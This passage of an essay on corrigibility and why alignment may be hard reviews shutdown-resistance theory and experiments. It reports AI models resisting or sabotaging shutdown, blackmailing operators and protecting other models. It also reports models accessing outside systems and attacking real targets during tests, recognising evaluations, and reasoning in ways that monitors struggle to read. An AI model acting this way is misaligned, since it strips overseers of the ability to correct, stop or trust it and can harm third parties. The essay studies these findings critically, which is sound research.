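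Thornley's remedy is an agent with incomplete preferences, which compares two possible histories only if they have the same length. Such a broom would rather spend ten minutes filling the cauldron than ten minutes idle, but it would have no preference between running for ten minutes and running for an hour. A slight improvement to either option would break an exact tie, which is why θ needs constant adjustment, but a missing preference can remain after such an improvement.

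Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents of this kind in small grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to make the game longer. The agents learned to choose almost at random between short and long games, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they got. Thorstad objects that an agent that is neutral about length will pass up the longer game about half the time, however many coins the longer game offers, so the loss has no upper limit. The experiments also don't show whether anyone can train the same neutrality into a system that plans in the real world.

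Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five of the 2015 paper's criteria across a certain class of environments. These environments contain a shutdown action that earns zero forever, an action that rewires the agent's reward to a very high constant, and catastrophic states that the reward function wrongly scores as positive. The result has two limits. Fixing the reward for shutdown at zero excludes any compensation like θ, and a reward function that fails across the whole class might still work in an environment without the rewiring action or the wrongly scored states.

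Nayebi's alternative ranks five separate objectives: deferring to the human, preserving access to the off switch, telling the truth, avoiding large or irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can outweigh a failure to defer. In a one-round game where the assistant can act, wait for the human or switch itself off, the best policy is always to wait. A further theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents, and limits the chance of failure if the system learns each objective to within a small error. The theorem depends heavily on that assumption. Nayebi describes the remaining problem as the ordinary machine learning one of data coverage and generalization, but Soares's worry in the talk was that a learned goal could match the intended one throughout training and diverge afterwards. Nayebi also proves that no general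 procedure can decide whether an agent that someone has tampered with will ever become incorrigible, though checks over a limited period are possible.

Thorstad doubts that this literature shows, as people claim, that it would be hard to shut down an AI system that was about to cause an existential catastrophe. Thornley's theorem leaves out the request to shut down. An urgent request, he argues, is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, so an agent that cares at all about people's welfare or wishes would have a reason to stop. Thorstad compares such an agent to a dog that would like to eat something foul off the street but drops it when told to. He also criticizes a 2023 result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, who assume that we can learn nothing from training about how an agent will behave in situations it never met there. By that reasoning, an agent that had learned not to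 steal garden snakes might well steal an albino one.

Whether Thorstad's reply works depends on how much the agent cares about anything beyond its task. Mickey's broom cares about nothing else, so it would treat an urgent request only as a sign that the cauldron may stay empty. Thorstad grants that his reply fails for an agent like this, but thinks anyone who expects real systems to resemble it should argue for that. His demand is fair, since a system can have a flawed goal and still care somewhat about people. But Soares and his co-authors wanted corrigibility to protect against mistakes in the goal, and a shutdown mechanism that works only when the system cares enough about people gives less protection the worse the mistake is.

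### Do language models resist shutdown?

The experiments on language models mostly test whether operators can stop a system and whether it interferes with the switch. They provide little evidence about whether a system would protect its switch from accidental damage, which is where utility indifference fails.

*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of simple math problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut it down. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Results varied greatly with the model and the wording. According to Thorstad, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of trials when nobody had told them to allow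 shutdown. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered its rate to 2%. Oddly, the models obeyed less often when the instruction was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions.

*Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro with a stricter measure that counted anything but immediate compliance as failure. The model complied 84% of the time when warned in advance to allow shutdown. It complied in all of 1,000 trials once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority over the math problems and explained how to carry it out. It did so again when told that it would be wiped and replaced by a newer model. The team concluded that conflicting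 instructions explained the behavior better than a survival drive, but did not claim that its wording would work everywhere.

This is good evidence against a fear of death, but Soares's argument never relied on one. A model that avoids shutdown because it still has problems to solve is doing what the milk robot does. A critic made this point in the discussion under Google DeepMind's post, adding that a clear instruction may outweigh the model's reasoning about its task while leaving that reasoning in place. A defender of the study replied that protecting one assigned task is much narrower than a general tendency toward self-preservation, and that the experiment gives no evidence of the general kind. Both can be right. The results fit Soares's account of the incentive, but not a system that pursues its score regardless of instructions.

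Another explanation is that the models act as if they were still in training and a hidden grader will score the finished task. One reader of the first write-up of the math experiment changed the prompt to say that, after a warning, shutting down would earn the points. With that prompt, o3 and o4-mini each avoided shutdown in 0 of 100 trials. OpenAI reports that several frontier models, at points during their training, reason explicitly about what a grader will reward without special prompting. It cautions that such reasoning is a poor measure, since a model can act on beliefs about a grader without writing them down.

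Google DeepMind researchers reached a related conclusion in March 2026 about other experiments, in which models had resorted to blackmail or sabotage to avoid shutdown. Kahn (2026), in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, reports that the behavior came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the assigned goal. It almost disappeared without such language, which businesses rarely use in their prompts.

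Other results make it harder to attribute the whole pattern to prompts that stress the goal. Kahn also describes a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which seven models were given tasks that would get another model shut down if done faithfully. The prompts did not stress the goal, yet all seven models acted at significant rates to protect the other model. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of trials when another model was present and 1% when it was alone. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* describes a Google DeepMind test in which a model had to summarize a budget that recommended replacing it. Removing a sentence about wiping the model's weights cut sabotage from 6.2% to 0.2%, so a threat to the model affected its behavior in this test, although such a threat had made no difference in the math test.

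*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, October 2026), the broadest study, inserted a shutdown request partway through records of AI agents at work and recorded how a model responded. It ran 63,000 tests on seven models, which could check a digital signature to confirm that the request came from their operator. The models failed to comply 0.8% of the time on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 3.6% on the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4% in real sessions with software developers.

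In the developer sessions, 60.8% of the failures came from models that asked for the check, got confirmation and still did not stop. In about a quarter of the failures there, the model said that the task came first, which is close to the reasoning Soares described. Yet 18.5% came from models that agreed to stop and then chose the option to postpone, which looks more like confusion. On Terminal-Bench, the most common reason models gave was that the request seemed suspicious. Biyani and colleagues mostly measured whether a model kept working, which is a milder failure than sabotaging the switch.

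They also ran the two benchmarks without the signature check, and planted false shutdown requests in files and query results that the models read during their tasks. These are the results on Terminal-Bench:

| Model | Failed to comply, with signature check | Failed to comply, without it | Stopped for a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
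| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Soares's conditions assume that the system knows who is pressing the button. Without the signature check, the models that obeyed their operators most reliably were also the easiest for a stranger to stop. Gemini 3.1 Pro ignored only 4% of genuine requests but stopped for 26 of 32 false ones. Qwen stopped for none of the false requests but ignored nearly half of the genuine ones.

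## Evolution, rockets, space probes and computer security: why Soares expected alignment to be hard

The broom and its button are toy problems, so Soares offers four propositions to show that such problems matter in the real world. He thinks these propositions make alignment critically important but do not mean that humanity is doomed.

The first is orthogonality, which means that a system's capability does not determine its goals. Soares says a programmer could build a machine that keeps looking for better ways to fill cauldrons and never gets bored. He is answering some people who insist that a machine told to fill a cauldron would give up the job as unworthy once it became clever enough. He grants that a programmer could go out of their way to build that kind of machine too.

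The second proposition is instrumental convergence. A few subgoals, such as staying in operation, acquiring resources and learning about the environment, help with almost any goal. That is why Russell's milk robot takes the safer road and why the broom has a reason to avoid suspension. The remaining two propositions are that general-purpose AI will probably make large and rapid gains in capability, and that aligning it looks difficult.

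MIRI's transcript combines the four propositions into one argument. Orthogonality implies that AI systems won't come to share human goals on their own, and convergence implies that systems with very different goals will tend to compete with people for control of limited resources. Rapid gains would give those systems a strong advantage. The fourth proposition means that nobody should expect an easy way to give them the right goals or remove their reasons to compete.

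The first two steps are weaker than they look. Soares's argument for orthogonality shows which systems are possible, not which goals training tends to produce. Convergence is a matter of degree, since a broom that stops once it is 99.9% confident the cauldron is full gains little from extra resources. Competition for resources follows most clearly from open-ended goals.

### Large and rapid gains

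Soares expects rapid gains partly because the human brain is far from the limits of what hardware can do. People also take decades to train, and they exchange ideas slowly. He argues that if a new mind could become a leading scientist in ten minutes and pass its knowledge to colleagues almost instantly, it could have an enormous advantage even without better hardware or algorithms.

Soares describes several ways that progress could jump. A company like Google might buy a promising startup and give it huge numbers of processors. A system might get large-scale internet access for the first time, or researchers might find a better algorithm. A system might improve its own design, then use the improvement to find others until it runs out of easy ones. Soares gives no speed or date for any of this, so later evidence can support or weaken the proposition but can hardly refute it.

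Some of the best evidence is a record of how well OpenAI's models predict text, which the company's chief scientist published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next piece of a text. If it gave the correct piece a probability of p, its loss on that piece is −log p, so a lower average loss means better prediction. Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the record for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same unseen sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the resources spent on training, would have suggested a slowdown.

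In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offered a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI, on this account, had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and used computing power that had accumulated in the meantime. gw isn't certain of this, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. If it is right, the acceleration isn't evidence of AI improving itself. It would still fit Soares's proposition, because a lab that suddenly uses stored-up ideas and hardware is in much the same position as the startup that Google buys.

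Anthropic's Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. But progress on other measures had already sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared several curves on four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, driven by models that reason at length before they answer. Soares was right to expect fast progress, but so far it has come through a series of models over months and years, which gives developers some chance to learn from each one.

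### What evolution rewarded and what people want

Soares expects training to produce the wrong goals mainly because of how the human brain evolved. Natural selection is the only process known to have produced a general intelligence. It works by hill climbing, keeping small changes that help and discarding those that don't, with no foresight. Soares concludes that a crude method can produce general intelligence with enough brute force.

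He then says that evolution selected brains by one simple standard, genetic fitness, yet people don't have genetic fitness as their goal. They want love, justice, beauty, good food and many other things that went along with surviving and reproducing on the ancestral savanna. While those things went along with fitness, people who wanted sex and company left about as many descendants as people who wanted descendants, so selection didn't favor either. Birth control separated the two, and people who use it are pursuing what they want at the expense of genetic fitness.

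Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's internal numbers in whatever direction improves its score. Soares argues that gradient descent, like evolution, is a search guided by results, so by default he expects the learned goal to diverge from the rewarded one in the same way when the system meets new environments or has many more options.

If Soares is right, good test results can't show that a system has the intended goal, because a system with a mere correlate of that goal will get the same scores until circumstances change. This is why he calls the ability to check a system's internal targets the most important part of alignment.

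### Does evolution tell us anything about training?

The best-known objection comes from *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), by the AI researcher Quintin Pope. Pope disputes a related argument, that AI capabilities will suddenly explode as humanity's did. He replies that the human explosion had causes specific to evolution. The animals of each generation take billions of learning steps between them during their lives, but this learning is lost when they die, and only a slight change in the balance of genes carries over. Culture let humans pass on what they had learned, so they advanced far faster than their genes changed.

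Gradient descent doesn't throw away its learning in this way. Pope argues that to recreate the human case, a developer would have to deliberately build a second learning process inside the first and give it an objective that doesn't mention human values. The developer would also have to give this inner process billions of times more optimization power than the outer one and let it run without supervision.

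The same difference matters for goals. Evolution changed genes, which lay out a brain that then learns for itself, so it could not correct a particular adult who wanted the wrong thing. Developers can adjust a network directly and train against bad behavior that they notice. Early humans also had no concept of genetic fitness to value, whereas a language model has a detailed concept of what people want, which training might turn into its goal.

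*We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls Pope's account of evolutionary history misleading. Some animals pass on what they learn (young songbirds, for instance, learn songs from adults), so the arrival of culture can't fully explain humanity's rise. Other critics object that Pope's standard would rule out almost any historical comparison, since the causes are never quite the same. Pope illustrates his standard with an imaginary carmaker, EVO-Inc, whose record is no guide to other companies' cars because it uses landmines as hubcaps.

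Critics also point to models that reason at length before answering, which resemble a process within a process more than the models of early 2023 did. The resemblance is partial, because developers also train that reasoning and can often read it.

Evolution shows that strict selection for one thing can produce a mind that wants something else. It doesn't show that this always happens, and presumably a few people do want as many descendants as possible. We also can't tell from a single case, under such different conditions, how often training will go wrong. Soares's "by default" is a stronger claim than evolution can support, but his worry about relying on scores holds even if training doesn't go wrong by default, because two different goals can produce the same behavior in training.

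### Looking inside the system

Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, has advanced a lot since 2017, but it still can't do what Soares asked for. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into components and describing how these interact. That has proved difficult, and Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that the team now focuses on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

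Translating internal activity into text has worked better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model. One turns a list of numbers from inside the model into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Both copies score higher when the recovery is more accurate. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In another experiment, AI agents with the tool did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

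The training rewards descriptions that allow the numbers to be recovered, but does not directly reward them for being true or clear to a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their case studies with independent methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

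Some researchers think the field gave up on the fuller understanding too early. Individual neurons often seem to do unrelated jobs. One well-known neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks tangle concepts together arbitrarily. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, blames much of this on flawed architectures and weak tools. He and his colleagues had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of an early vision model. He reports that after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, find that neurons in language models are also predictable and easy to describe briefly.

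These results may make a full account of a network more feasible. But a goal is unlikely to sit in one neuron, and someone who could describe every neuron would still have to work out what goals the network as a whole has. Soares wanted to know what a model would do with far more power, which is much harder to establish than whether it believes at a given moment that it is being tested.

### Rockets and computer security

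Soares says he thinks alignment is hard mainly because of his own experience working on it. For an audience without that experience, he offers three comparisons with engineering.

He begins by responding to people who say that safety work on self-driving cars and other narrow systems will carry over to general AI because "it's all just AI". He says that rockets and airplanes are likewise all materials science and aerodynamics, yet a far higher proportion of rockets explode than airplanes crash. Rockets go through a wider range of temperatures and pressures, more quickly, and carry more explosive material, so a small defect is more likely to destroy them.

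The corresponding stress on an AI system comes from its ability to model people. Suppose it can model how its operators' actions affect its success, how their beliefs affect those actions, and how it can influence those beliefs. Deception then becomes an option, and a small error in the system's goal can do much more harm than the same error would in a system that only recognizes road signs. The rocket comparison explains why more capability can make old defects dangerous. It gives no estimate of how likely a disaster is, and engineers made rockets more reliable partly by studying the ones that blew up.

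Soares uses computer security to illustrate a different difficulty. A program may have a dozen flaws that are harmless in ordinary use, but an intelligent attacker can find them all and chain them together. He argues that a powerful search for high scores can find the same rare flaws without any hostility, because the highest scores often lie in extreme and unusual situations. He doesn't want researchers to treat an AI system as an attacker and try to outsmart it, which he calls "a losing game".

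Suppose, for example, that one plan in a million exploits a flaw in the scoring rule and scores higher than any plan that doesn't. A system that examines 1,000 plans at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. A system that examines ten million is almost certain to find one and choose it for its high score.

Soares's practical example is an experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a simple evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. They were astonished that the resulting circuit did not use the capacitor. As Soares tells it, the algorithm had turned the circuit's tracks into a radio that picked up an oscillating signal from the test device and replayed it. In a computer simulation without radio waves, the algorithm might have behaved as intended. In the physical world, even a very unintelligent search found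 a solution that the experimenters had not imagined.

Language models have since found stranger routes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally set up a hacking test that was impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote a program and ran it on an outside service on the open internet to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage. Unlike the circuit, this model could reason about the people who had built the test and where they might keep the answer.

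### Space probes and gradual release

NASA can update a distant probe's software only if the antenna, the receiver and the code that installs updates all work. If one of those is faulty, nobody can fix it. Soares says developers can likewise correct a smarter-than-human system after deployment only if the parts that let them do so worked correctly from the start.

He says that, as one precaution, NASA has three teams separately write software to the same specification, and the probe follows the majority when the programs disagree. If each program gave a wrong answer 1% of the time, and the errors were independent, at least two would be wrong about 0.03% of the time. This protects against mistakes in carrying out the specification, but not against a mistake in the specification itself. Three AI systems trained on the same misleading feedback could all agree on the wrong goal.

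An obvious reply is that companies release AI in steps and correct each version before building the next, rather than launching it once and losing touch with it. AISI, for example, reported in August 2026 that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest tests, tightened controls on internet access, added real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designed the tests. By October it could resume most of them, whereas a probe operator can't stop a mission for two months to rebuild the equipment.

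This reply is strong, but it depends on problems showing up in tests before they do serious harm. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development, so a system may have its first chance to do harm before anyone decides to release it.

Models also increasingly recognize tests. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. In METR's *Notes*, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor describe a study of 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, which found that recent models are getting better at telling the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap.

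A model that considers whether it is being tested may not be sure of it or behave differently because of it, and it might raise the possibility in real work too. The finding still matters for the evolution argument, because if a model can tell tests from real use, good behavior in tests may not carry over to real use, just as wanting sex no longer had to lead to children once people had contraception. Suspecting a test can also cause harm directly. In Anthropic's hacking incidents, models attacked real companies partly because they had convinced themselves that the systems were simulated.

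Besides testing AI systems before use, developers can monitor them in use, typically by having one AI model review another's actions and written reasoning. That safeguard is getting weaker too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties it relies on are deteriorating, some faster than they had expected. Lindsey gives the example of Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

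So far, people have noticed the known failures and been able to respond, which is better than the probe comparison would suggest. But Soares was talking about systems smarter than the people correcting them. Gradual release is a good answer to him only while each new system is similar enough to the last that people can notice and survive its mistakes, and faster progress makes that harder to arrange.

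Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, keeps the comparisons with space probes and computer security and adds five pages on how nuclear reactors work and why Chernobyl happened. The reviewer in Transformer's *Book Review* found those pages misplaced, but the reactor adds to the talk's comparisons because a runaway chain reaction can outpace the people trying to control it. If AI systems begin to design their successors, developers may likewise have less time to find a fault in one system before the next arrives.
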